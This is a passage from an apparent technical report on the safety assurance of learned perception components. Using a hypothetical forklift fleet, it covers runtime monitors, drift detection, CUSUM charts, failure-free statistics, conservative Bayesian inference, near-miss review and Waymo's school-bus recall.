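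There were no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, which for the forklifts would mean 36,000 needless stops in a million encounters. With only 31 failures in the test, the detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79%.

Yang and Wang also used the safety rule to count the detector's failures, so the test mostly covered the kind of failure that the rule describes. In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. They propose a new rule that forbids such mislabelling. Checking it requires data on which objects are real pedestrians, which a simulator already has but a truck would need a second sensor to obtain. The original rule also doesn't cover a person whom the detector overlooks from the start, because that rule applies only after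 the detector has recognised someone.

### Whether the monitor fails with the model

Suppose the forklift company relies on a monitor to catch 99% of the detector's misses. If the detector misses a person in one of every 10,000 encounters, only one miss in a million encounters would get past both, which is the SIL 2 limit at one encounter an hour. But the 99% may have been measured on easy cases. If the monitor tends to fail on the same people as the detector and catches only half of the misses, one in 20,000 encounters ends in a miss, which is 50 times the limit.

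Under TR 5469, a monitor may use AI, but designers should consider how independent it is of the system it monitors. Independence also matters when several models vote, and TR 5469 describes training them independently so that they are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases".

Experience with conventional software gives reason to doubt this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that people wrote independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial common failures. In a larger study by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as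 much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

These were programs rather than trained detectors, but some inputs are hard for any model. A person half hidden behind reflective film, for example, will be hard to detect for most networks trained on warehouse photographs, even if different teams built them.

A monitor that depends on a model's own internal values can become less effective when inputs are noisy. On clean images, Dario and colleagues' internal-state monitor caught about 20% of the network's errors. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong four times as often, but the monitor caught only about 6% of the errors because the noise had also disturbed the values the monitor relied on.

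Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor drew some of its information from a separate image model. A monitor that used only this separate model reached 69.1%, compared with 84.5% for the combined monitor, so complete separation is not always best for accuracy. However, the detector and the combined monitor were trained on the same set of photographs. They also received the same image at the same moment, so if glare erased a person from that image, neither could detect them.

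TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors to make shared failures less likely. For the forklifts, a different kind of sensor is probably the most useful, because sun that dazzles a camera may not affect a laser scanner. Both sensors may still miss a person kneeling behind a pallet, hidden from the camera and below the scanner's beam. The company should test the detector and the monitor on the same difficult scenes and count how often both fail together, because this cannot be calculated from their separate failure rates.

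### Using monitor activations as field data

When a monitor activates, Yang and Wang's system stores the input, the detector's output and the rule that the output broke. Engineers can later use the case to retrain the detector, or they may find that the rule was too strict. For the forklifts, the record should also include the monitor's score, the forklift's speed and location, the software versions, and images from a few seconds before and after the alarm.

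Suppose reviewers examine 500 of the monitor's alarms and find that the detector had missed a person in 20 of them. The company then knows that 4% of the alarms were justified and can see which aisles produce the false ones. It still does not know how many people both the detector and the monitor missed, and retraining the detector only on images from these alarms would leave those cases out.

An intervention can hide what would have happened without it. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) note in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* that stopping a robot's task early hides whether it would have failed. Similarly, if an alarm stops a forklift, nobody learns whether the detector would have found the person a moment later. The detector can keep running during the stop, but it doesn't get the closer views it would have had if the forklift had kept moving. The company should therefore record such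 a case as a possible miss until someone has reviewed it.

A sudden rise in activations could come from a change in the warehouse, a faulty detector update, or a dirty sensor on the monitor itself, and the rise alone does not show which. Slow changes across the fleet are even harder to interpret and need statistical methods.

### Checking the monitor after release

Jadhav and colleagues provide direct evidence that monitors can go out of date. They studied a monitor trained to predict task failures in models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They measured how often the monitor gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful run of the same task. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance. On recordings of four models controlling real robot arms, an unchanged monitor averaged 0.62 on its original task. Its average fell to 0.54 after a switch to another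 task and a new version of the model.

The researchers then let the monitor adjust its final layer after each run, based on whether the run had succeeded. This version averaged 0.66 after the switch. It was no better than the unchanged monitor in the first ten runs, but in runs 21 to 30 it reached 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the unchanged monitor. Before the switch it did worse than the unchanged monitor, at 0.56, so constant adjustment reduces performance when nothing has changed. The researchers used 434 recorded runs and have not yet tried the method on a live robot.

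A monitor that can stop a forklift influences a safety function, so TR 5469's example classification would not allow it to keep learning in service. Jadhav and colleagues also found in simulation that false alarms stayed near their 10% target overall but rose to 19–37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The forklift company could use the new outcomes to update the monitor, then test and approve the update before installing it on the trucks.

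Each new version of the detector requires retesting the monitor. Retraining changes the network's internal values, so a monitor that compares them with stored values may start to raise false alarms or miss errors, even if the detector itself improves. The company can replay a fixed set of known failures through the detector and monitor before each release. On the truck, a technician can cover the lens or dim the lamps to check that an alarm still reaches the brakes.

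The monitor's threshold, like that of a safety performance indicator, should change only with formal approval. If warehouse staff complain about needless stops, raising the threshold will solve their problem the same day, but nobody will notice that the monitor is missing more unsafe cases.

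## What field data can show about drift and failure rates

The forklift fleet takes nearly 100 million camera images a day, but the company knows who was in front of the truck only in the few images that someone has reviewed. The company can detect a change in the images within days. It needs weeks to detect whether trucks are stopping too close to people more often, and years to show that dangerous failures are as rare as SIL 2 requires.

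### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A distribution test compares recent inputs with a reference sample, usually from the time of validation, and needs no correct answers. One of the oldest is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one number at a time, such as the average brightness of an image. For each brightness *b*, the company calculates the share of reference images that are no brighter than *b*, called *F*₀(*b*), and the same share for last week's images, *F*₁(*b*). The test result is the largest gap between the two:

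*D* = max |*F*₁(*b*) − *F*₀(*b*)|

Even if nothing has changed, chance produces some gap. With *n* images in each sample, it pushes *D* above about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) only 5% of the time, so the company can use that value as its alarm threshold. If 30% of the reference images have a brightness of 80 or less, compared with 36% of last week's, and the gap is no larger at any other brightness, *D* is 0.06. That would raise an alarm with 4,000 images in each sample, where the threshold is 0.030, but not with 500, where it is 0.086.

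The company would do better to test a few thousand images, spread over trucks, aisles and shifts, than everything the cameras recorded. With a million images in each sample, the threshold falls to 0.002, so the test would flag a difference of 0.2 percentage points, which is unlikely to affect safety. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but neighbouring frames are not.

Researchers usually compress each image into a short list of numbers and compare the lists, because brightness captures little of what is in an image. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. The numbers came from a network that compresses images, from the outputs of the diagnostic model, or from both. To test sensitivity, Kore and colleagues artificially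 raised the share of male patients. With 500 images per sample, the test never came close to raising an alarm, and with 4,000 it raised one only after a 40% increase. Sensitivity also depended on which patients became more common. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The length of the period examined can also affect whether a test detects a shift. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients in Toronto. Their test found no shift when they treated the COVID-19 pandemic as one period, but with a moving window of 14 days it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A forklift company that compared whole years of data could similarly miss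 a shift caused by three weeks of low autumn sun.

### When a change in the inputs is harmless

In the chest X-ray study, the drift test reacted to the arrival of COVID-19, but the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, found a similar pattern in hospital records. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths, then applied it to each later half-year. The patients changed over time, but the model performed little or no worse. When they trained a model on adults up to 52 and applied it to older patients, its performance clearly fell.

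A change can be more harmful than an average suggests. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall measures moved by less than 3%, but the results for individual diseases moved more. For the forklifts, a stable overall detection rate would be weak evidence that new lamps had not made kneeling people harder to detect.

False alarms take up reviewers' time. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) simulates a monitor that uses changes in the inputs to decide when to check a case against the correct answer. After a harmless change, the monitor went on checking almost every case. A revised version adopted the new inputs as its reference once enough checked cases had shown that the risk was still acceptable. Its checking rate eventually fell below 1%, and it detected harmful changes just as quickly in the scenarios tested. The forklift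 company could do the same after new lamps arrive, provided that reviewed images justify each new reference. If it reset the reference after every alarm, it could accept a slow deterioration in small steps.

### When a harmful change leaves the inputs looking normal

A model can make more mistakes even when its inputs look familiar. This happened when the forklifts' speed changed, because the right answer for the same image changed too. It can also happen when the mix of familiar cases changes. The detector described earlier misses half of the people who kneel but nobody else. If the share of people kneeling doubles during a stocktake, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the number of misses also doubles. No single image looks unusual, and a brightness test with 4,000 images cannot detect a change of one in a thousand.

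*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) measured this blind spot in decision systems based on language models. The detectors, which included the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and cumulative sums, caught 97–99% of changes to a new subject area. They caught only 0–1% of changes in how often each class occurred, because each input still looked normal and the model was as confident as before. Every alarm threshold was set to give at most 5% false alarms in simulated streams, but some detectors reached 6–10% on fresh streams without any change.

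Subasri and colleagues' hospital study shows how hard it is to guess which changes matter. The drift test found no shift when two hospitals replaced a blood test for heart damage with a more sensitive one, though an engineer might well have expected that change to cause trouble. It did find a shift when a hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. After one of these changes, the model's score for ranking patients by risk, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.26 for people with diseases of the nervous system.

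Even an obvious shift can have causes with opposite effects on safety. Suppose the forklifts' detector reports 20% fewer people this month. The same output could result from fewer people walking in the aisles, which makes the warehouse safer, or from a camera update that blurred the images and caused the detector to miss people, which makes the warehouse more dangerous.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how guessing the wrong cause of a change in the data affects estimates of a model's performance. Their model predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers actually listened less. In another, a database error set the recorded listening of half the customers to zero. The researchers estimated the model's performance without using the new outcomes, using one method that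 assumed the customers had changed and another that assumed only the data had. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assume no change | Assume customers changed | Assume data changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, or both changes happened together, its estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore recommend recording faults in the data pipeline so that engineers can reproduce them on older data with known answers. On a forklift, this would mean logging camera settings, cleaning and software updates alongside the images.

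### Late answers and altered outcomes

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes a choice between counting errors and comparing distributions. Counting errors measures performance directly but requires knowing the correct answers. Comparing distributions can work without those answers but may flag changes that do not affect performance.

Correct answers often arrive late. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower will repay, and the forklift company has to wait for someone to look at the images. Reviewing a random sample helps only with common errors. At one encounter an hour, the SIL 2 limit allows the detector to miss one person in a million, so only about one in a thousand random samples of 1,000 encounters would contain a miss. Late stops happen 200 times a year, which is often enough to count them.

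Nguyen and colleagues designed a method to work without correct answers. It creates many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and measures the largest disagreement between any of them and the original. If this disagreement rises well above its usual level, the method raises an alarm. On a set of photographs known to be harder for the model, it did so in 40% of trials with ten images and 74% with fifty. Three of the older methods, which compare distributions, stayed at or below 5%, although their permitted false-alarm rate was 10%. On records of heart patients, however, the new method's detection rate with twenty cases was only 25% and varied widely between runs. The method could help the company choose which images to review first, but it is too erratic to replace the review.

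Sometimes a company changes the outcome by acting on a prediction. Suppose a hospital's model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of being readmitted. Nurses telephone all of them, and the calls prevent half the readmissions, so 20 patients return instead of 40. The model seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although it correctly predicted what would have happened without the calls.

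Leaving out the patients who received a call does not solve the problem, because those who remain are mostly the ones the model considered low-risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this selection can cause false alarms or long delays, and suggests comparing untreated patients who received the same predicted risk. The comparison is valid if treatment depends only on that prediction and other recorded facts, or if doctors also use unrecorded information but the resulting bias stays constant over time. As doctors come to trust the model more, they leave fewer high-risk patients untreated, and a decline in the model's performance takes longer to detect.

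A hospital could also pause the calls or choose at random who receives one. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain that the patients who aren't called then give an unbiased measure of the model's performance. Averaging the results of both groups without adjustment can make the worse of two models look like the better one. Their method adjusts the results of patients who were called so that those results can be included, which helps when a trial is small.

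The forklift company cannot switch off braking at random to measure how many collisions it prevents. It could randomise an extra precaution, such as a lower speed limit in some aisles, if the trucks are already safe enough without it. For emergency stops, reviewers have to use the recorded speeds and distances to estimate what would have happened without the stop, and the result depends on what they assume the person would have done.

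*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) mentions another aim for monitoring, which is to minimise people's exposure to a faulty model. This is a better aim for a safety function than a perfect estimate. If the company can't tell whether fewer detections mean fewer people or more misses, it can slow the trucks while it finds out.

### A cumulative-sum chart for late stops

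The forklifts' safety performance indicator allows 200 late stops a year, or 3.85 a week. The company wants to notice quickly if that rate doubles, without reacting to every bad week. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart does this by adding up how far each week's count exceeds a reference value and ignoring long quiet periods.

The reference value follows from comparing two explanations of a weekly count *x*. If late stops occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution. At twice the normal rate, *x* late stops are then 2^*x* × *e*^(−3.85) times as likely as at the normal rate. The logarithm of this ratio to base 2 is *x* − 3.85/ln 2, which is *x* − 5.55. A week with six or more late stops is therefore evidence of a doubling, and a week with five or fewer is evidence against it. Each week, the company updates the sum *S*:

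*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *x* − 5.55)

The zero keeps a quiet spring from building up a credit that would hide a bad summer. With an illustrative alarm limit of 7, four weeks might look like this:

| Week | Late stops | Count minus 5.55 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.45 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 9 | 3.45 | 7.35 |

The alarm comes in week four. The sum adds base-2 logarithms, so a value of 7 means that the counts since the sum was last zero are 2⁷, or 128, times as likely at the doubled rate as at the normal one.

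No single week in the table is very unusual. At the normal rate, a week with nine or more late stops happens about once in 58 weeks. A rule based only on single weeks would need a limit of 11 to keep false alarms about nine years apart, and none of the four weeks would have triggered it. If the rate doubled, that rule would take six weeks on average to detect the change. The CUSUM chart takes about four, with false alarms more than ten years apart.

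These figures depend on the counts being independent and the normal rate being known. If a busy season brings more people into the aisles, the chart will raise an alarm even though the detector is no worse. The company should still investigate, because more people are in danger, but the remedy may be a different aisle layout. The company also has to check the alarm limit on data it did not use to set it. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* reports simulations in which two such limits were set to give an average of 200,000 cases between false alarms. On new data, the averages were about 154,000 and 192,000.

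*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tests whether the average error since monitoring began has risen too far above its original level. It limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, but it detects a change more slowly after a long good record. If the forklifts' rate of late stops doubled after 100 normal weeks, the average would take another 25 weeks to rise by 20%. By then, they would have made nearly 100 additional late stops. The CUSUM chart is the better choice for detecting a sudden change.

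### What a record without failures shows

Late stops are a warning sign, but the SIL 2 limit concerns dangerous failures. The formula that gave three million test hours before release also works for hours in service. If the fleet has had no dangerous failure in *n* hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate *λ* is the value at which the chance of such a record falls to 5%:

*e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* = 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

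By the statistical rule of three, a company whose systems run for a million hours a year needs three years without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such failures is below one per million hours.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the confidence level describes the test. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this good would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the forklifts meet the limit, because that probability also depends on what the company knew about them beforehand.

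A fleet whose true failure rate is half the SIL 2 limit would usually fail this test, because its chance of going three years without a failure is *e*^(−1.5), or 22%. After one failure, the company can still show that the fleet meets the limit, but the bound rises to 4.74/*n*, so it needs 4.74 million hours in total.

New software causes a bigger problem. If the company releases a new detector every quarter, each version runs for 250,000 hours. If a version has no failures in that time, the data support an upper bound on its failure rate of 3 per 250,000 hours, or 12 per million, which is twelve times the SIL 2 limit. After three years, the fleet has the required three million hours, but they are split among twelve detectors. Adding them together assumes that all twelve were equally safe. They may not have been, because according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, adding more and more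 common cases to the training data can steer a model away from rare but real ones.

### Failures missing from the record

The rule of three covers only recorded failures. If the records contain a fraction *q* of all dangerous failures, a record with no failures shows only that *q* × *λ* is below 3/*n*, so the bound on the true rate is 3/(*qn*). The forklift company would need six years without a recorded failure, instead of three, if half the failures went unrecorded, and no number of years would be enough if none were recorded.

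Even injuries sometimes go unreported. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of driving in the United States, but an estimated total of 103. For crashes, it gives 190 reported and an estimated total of 382. A company that compared its own complete crash log with the police figures for human drivers would make its vehicles look about twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are. If the company's log were the incomplete one, its vehicles would look safer than they are.

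The company can estimate how many events are missing from its records if two sources record the same kind of event independently. Suppose the laser scanners find 30 late stops, staff report 20, and 10 appear in both lists. The scanners found half of the events that staff reported, so they probably found about half of all events, which suggests a total of 60. The two lists contain 40 different events, leaving about 20 that neither source recorded. This method, known as capture–recapture, gives too low a total if both sources overlook the same events. Both might miss a late stop for a person kneeling behind a pallet, so the estimate is least reliable for the hard-to-see people the company most needs to know about.

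### Borrowing evidence from earlier use

Engineers have long cited a component's good service record to justify reusing it, which functional safety standards call a "proven in use" argument. The argument essentially requires that the component has not changed, that the new conditions resemble the old ones, and that a failure would have appeared in the records. These requirements are reasonable for a relay that has worked in thousands of similar machines.

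A trained detector has trouble with all of them. Suppose the supplier says that the van version of its detector has run for 40 million hours without a known dangerous failure. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of 0.075 dangerous failures per million hours, far below the SIL 2 limit. But the vans drive on streets, where few people kneel behind pallets, and the forklifts' version has been trained differently. A van driver who brakes in time can also prevent a miss from becoming a known failure. The 40 million hours may be good evidence about the camera's electronics, but they provide very little evidence about how well the forklifts' version detects people.

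Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of how much driving such evidence requires. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the fleet 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Google's fleet had 55 vehicles at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

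A large fleet in service can accumulate miles much faster. If 40,000 driverless vans each ran for 1,000 hours a year at the same speed, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over three months. The main obstacle would then be that the software, roads and weather do not stay the same for long enough.

A low average rate also does not show who bears the risk. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a discussion of the RAND report on a mailing list for safety engineers, Philip Koopman argues that "risk hot-spots" also matter, such as when a new technology moves risk from one group to another. If the forklifts injured fewer people overall but more of those who kneel to repair the racks, the fleet average would still improve.

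### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three does not account for careful design, simulation or earlier tests. Bayesian inference can include them in the prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and is updated as evidence arrives. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior, so Zhao, Robu and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

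For the forklifts, suppose an assessor is 90% confident before release that the rate is at most 0.1 dangerous failures per million hours. The company wants 95% confidence that it is below one. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1, the worst rate within the target, and the other 10% just above one, where a bad detector has the best chance of going unnoticed. After *n* million hours without a failure, the confidence is

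0.9*e*^(−0.1*n*) / (0.9*e*^(−0.1*n*) + 0.1*e*^(−*n*))

With this method, an assessor who starts at 90% confidence reaches 95% after 0.83 million hours without failures, or ten months, compared with three years under the rule of three. The time saved depends on the prior. An assessor who starts at 80% needs 1.7 million hours, and one who starts at 50% needs 3.3 million, more than the rule of three requires. A single quarter without failures raises confidence from 90% to only 92%. The method is useful because the assessor has to write down a belief that others can challenge, but a reviewer should spend more time on the evidence for that belief than on the formula.

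Failures are harder to include in the calculation. Published versions of the method were originally for conventional safety software, which might contain no faults at all. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that autonomous vehicles rely on machine learning and will sometimes fail, so the calculation has to allow for failures in the record.

Correlated results can mislead even a cautious assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that when an assessor is not certain that successive outcomes are independent, confidence can first rise and then fall towards zero as failure-free results accumulate. A very long run without failures can mean that the software is good or that conditions have stayed easy. A million failure-free hours in bright, empty aisles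 would fit either explanation. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a record with some failures can even allow confidence to approach certainty, presumably because the failures help show that conditions were not always easy.

### The effect of incomplete failure records

Salako and Muhammad mainly asked what happens when a log records that a safety monitor failed but not how. Their monitor checks each action an autonomous vehicle is about to take and allows or blocks it. It can fail by blocking a safe action or allowing a dangerous one. On a forklift, the first failure would be a needless stop, and the second would be not stopping for a person.

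In the example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is below about one in ten billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a limit on that probability. If the monitor never fails, there are no failures to classify, so the missing detail makes no difference and all four versions of the calculation require the same number of decisions.

The researchers calculated how many more correct decisions the monitor would need after a single failure before confidence returned to 95%. When the first failure came after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knew the failure's type needed about ten trillion more, while the calculation without the type required only about a thousandth as many. The forklifts' detector makes about 36 billion decisions a year across the fleet, at ten a second on each truck, so ten trillion would take about 280 years.

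A skeptical assessor might believe that a good monitor sometimes blocks a safe action but almost never allows a dangerous one. Allowing a dangerous action would then be surprising for a good monitor, and so strong evidence that this one is not good. If the log entry is only the word "failure", this evidence is lost, because a needless stop would explain the entry just as well. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never allow a dangerous action, confidence drops to zero after such a failure and no later record can restore it.

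These results come from mathematics with illustrative numbers, and the gap of a thousand is for one extreme case. But leaving out the failure types is an easy mistake to make, because the calculation without them also uses the least favourable prior and so looks cautious. If the types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the detailed calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest result. With two unclassified failures on the forklifts, the company would repeat it for two needless stops, two missed people, and one of each.

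The study's results apply only if reviewers classify failures correctly, and only as long as neither the software nor its surroundings change significantly. The study also leaves out near misses and differences in severity. Salako and Muhammad describe related work that lets an assessor carry over some confidence from the old version to a new one, if the assessor can defend the belief that the change was an improvement. For a retrained detector, that belief depends on the tests the company runs before approving the new version.

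## Collecting field data and finding new hazards

The methods described so far count kinds of failure the company already records. A new hazard usually first appears as a single event that fits no existing category. For example, a technician might be kneeling behind a pallet wrapped in mirror-like film to repair a rack when a forklift passes within a hand's width of his back. The truck does not react because its detector missed him and its laser scanner's beam went over his head.

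### What triggers a recording

The fleet takes too many images to store, so each truck keeps the latest ones in a buffer and overwrites them unless something triggers a permanent recording. Emergency stops, monitor alarms and late stops are obvious triggers, but none occurred here. If the buffer holds one hour of images and the technician reports the event at the end of his shift, the truck will already have overwritten them. A button on every worker's radio could cheaply solve this by saving the buffers of all nearby trucks, and it would not depend on the sensors that failed to detect him.

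The recording also has to contain enough to explain the event. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, asked the robotaxi company Waymo for details of each incident. These included the software version, the location, how the company had learned of the event, and any exchange with remote staff. NHTSA also requested video from at least 30 seconds before the event until 30 seconds after it. In addition, it asked for a picture of the path the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users, which video alone does not show.

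NHTSA also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that records only failures cannot answer this, so it also has to record some ordinary encounters.

### What the recordings leave out

Companies usually record more where they expect trouble, which makes the raw counts misleading. Suppose the forklift company saves 10% of encounters in the maintenance aisles, where technicians work, and 0.1% elsewhere. In a year, reviewers find three people in the maintenance aisles and one elsewhere whom the detector noticed a second late. Each recorded case stands for ten in the maintenance aisles and a thousand elsewhere, so the estimated totals are 30 and 1,000. The second estimate rests on a single recording, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 5,600, which is a good reason to record more outside the maintenance aisles.

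Privacy is another limit, because the recordings show people at work. Employees may fear that managers will use the recordings to check who takes long breaks, and may then avoid pressing the button. The company can blur faces and delete images after 30 days, but blurring may hide whether someone was looking at the truck. If reviewers recognise a pattern in week ten, most of the images that could confirm it will have been deleted.

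The company could keep the images for weeks and a short description of each encounter, such as posture, distance and light level, for years, and should rule out using either to discipline workers. This is probably the best compromise, although the descriptions will contain only features that someone thought to list. If nobody listed reflective film, for example, a search of last year's descriptions will not find the encounters that involved it.

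### Reviewing near misses

A warehouse supervisor can explain why the technician was kneeling there, and the detector's supplier can rerun the images through the network. Someone who is not responsible for delivery targets should decide what the event means. The table shows four possible findings, with invented examples.

| Finding | Forklift example | What needs revising |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazard and cause, at the expected rate | Someone steps out from behind a rack | Nothing, but the event counts towards the total |
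| Known hazard and cause, above the expected rate | A new break room doubles the number of people in one aisle | The exposure estimate and the limits derived from it |
| Known hazard, new triggering condition | A technician kneels behind reflective film | The list of triggering conditions, the tests and perhaps the operating limits |
| New hazard | A truck stops for a person and its load slides onto someone else | The hazard analysis, starting with how severe the harm could be |

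Reviewers also need to judge how close an event came to causing harm, and distance alone is a poor measure of this when the truck does not stop. A truck moving at 2 m/s towards someone 60 centimetres away would reach them in 0.3 seconds. A truck moving at 0.2 m/s towards someone 40 centimetres away would take two seconds, long enough for most people to step aside.

Reviewers can easily dismiss an unexpected event as human error. For example, if an automated truck fails to detect a technician who has not put out a warning cone, a busy reviewer may enter "procedure not followed" and close the case. That entry may be accurate, but the truck would also have missed a technician whose cone had fallen over. A sensible rule is to let reviewers close a case as human error only after showing that the truck would have stopped if the person had followed the procedure.

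Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the remaining problems of Assurance 2.0, a method of writing possible objections into the safety case. They organise their own safety case under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Reviewers could check each heading so that they don't stop at the first cause they find. Here, the missing cone falls under "people", the film under "material", and the height of the scanner's beam under "measurement".

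### From one event to a triggering condition

One near miss does not show which circumstance mattered. Suppose the company searches its recordings and finds nine other kneeling people whom the detector missed, seven of them beside film-wrapped pallets. If 60% of all pallets are wrapped in film, seven or more of the nine would be beside one by chance about 23% of the time. If only 10% are, the chance is about three in a million. The company therefore needs recordings of ordinary encounters too, so that it can estimate how common the film is.

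Engineers can then stage the scene with dummies. Suppose the detector finds 50 of 50 standing dummies without reflective film and 49 of 50 with it. It finds 26 of 50 kneeling dummies without film, a weakness the company knew about, but only 3 of 50 with it. The triggering condition is therefore a kneeling person behind reflective film, which engineers would have missed if they had tested the film with only standing dummies.

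Such combinations are common. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, note that an obstacle in one place may be hazardous only if other obstacles stand in particular places. They use one language model to write scenarios for a simulated robot and a second to criticise them. After the simulations, they group the failures by score and look for common themes in the written descriptions, which helps them identify the triggering conditions. The forklift company could use this method to look for variations on the film if its simulator reproduces reflections realistically.

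### Updating the analysis, tests and operating limits

Engineers now have to add the finding to the documents they rely on, starting with the description of the operating domain. In the University of York's guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, engineers first describe this domain and the scenarios in it, then analyse how the system interacts with its surroundings and makes decisions, and from this derive the hazardous scenarios. If the description of the warehouse does not mention film, adding reflective surfaces to it makes engineers also consider steel doors, wet floors and the safety mirrors at aisle corners, whereas adding one hazardous scenario at the end would cover only this case.

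The staged scenes become tests for every later version. The company should withhold some of them from the developers, because a retrained network could otherwise learn those scenes and still fail on similar ones. The company can change the operating limits the same day by closing an aisle to trucks whenever someone is repairing a rack there.

If the reviewers work for the supplier and the warehouse company owns the hazard analysis, a finding about reflective surfaces can lead to a better detector while the analysis still omits them. An assessor can check for this by asking to see which test, limit or line in the analysis was changed in response to each of a few near misses from last year.

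### Medical devices and aviation

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to look for new hazards. Under clause 10 of the 2019 edition, they must collect information during and after production, including from users, people who install and maintain the device, and public sources. They must review it for previously unrecognised hazards, risks that have become unacceptable, and changes in the state of the art. If the information affects safety, they must reconsider the risk analysis and consider whether devices already in use need action. They must also evaluate the effect on their earlier risk-management work, when they can ask why that work missed the hazard.

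In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to identify which data the system needs to record for continuous safety assessment. They should then set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, watch for trends that reduce safety margins, and resolve the problems they find. The paper is guidance, and EASA began consulting on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025.

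Under ISO 14971, the technician's report of the near miss would count as information from a user, and the manufacturer would have to check whether it reveals a new hazard. However, the standard does not specify what the truck should have recorded. EASA's approach would make it more likely that the images exist, but one near miss would probably not cross a threshold. A standard for learned components would need to require manufacturers both to look for unrecognised hazards and to decide early what to record.

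### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis are an unusually well-documented case. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In 2024, the Austin school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who fail to stop, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

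NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. When some cars stopped for a school bus, the software now classified them as blocking it, and they drove on while its stop arm was still out. The old feature and the new prediction method caused this behaviour together.

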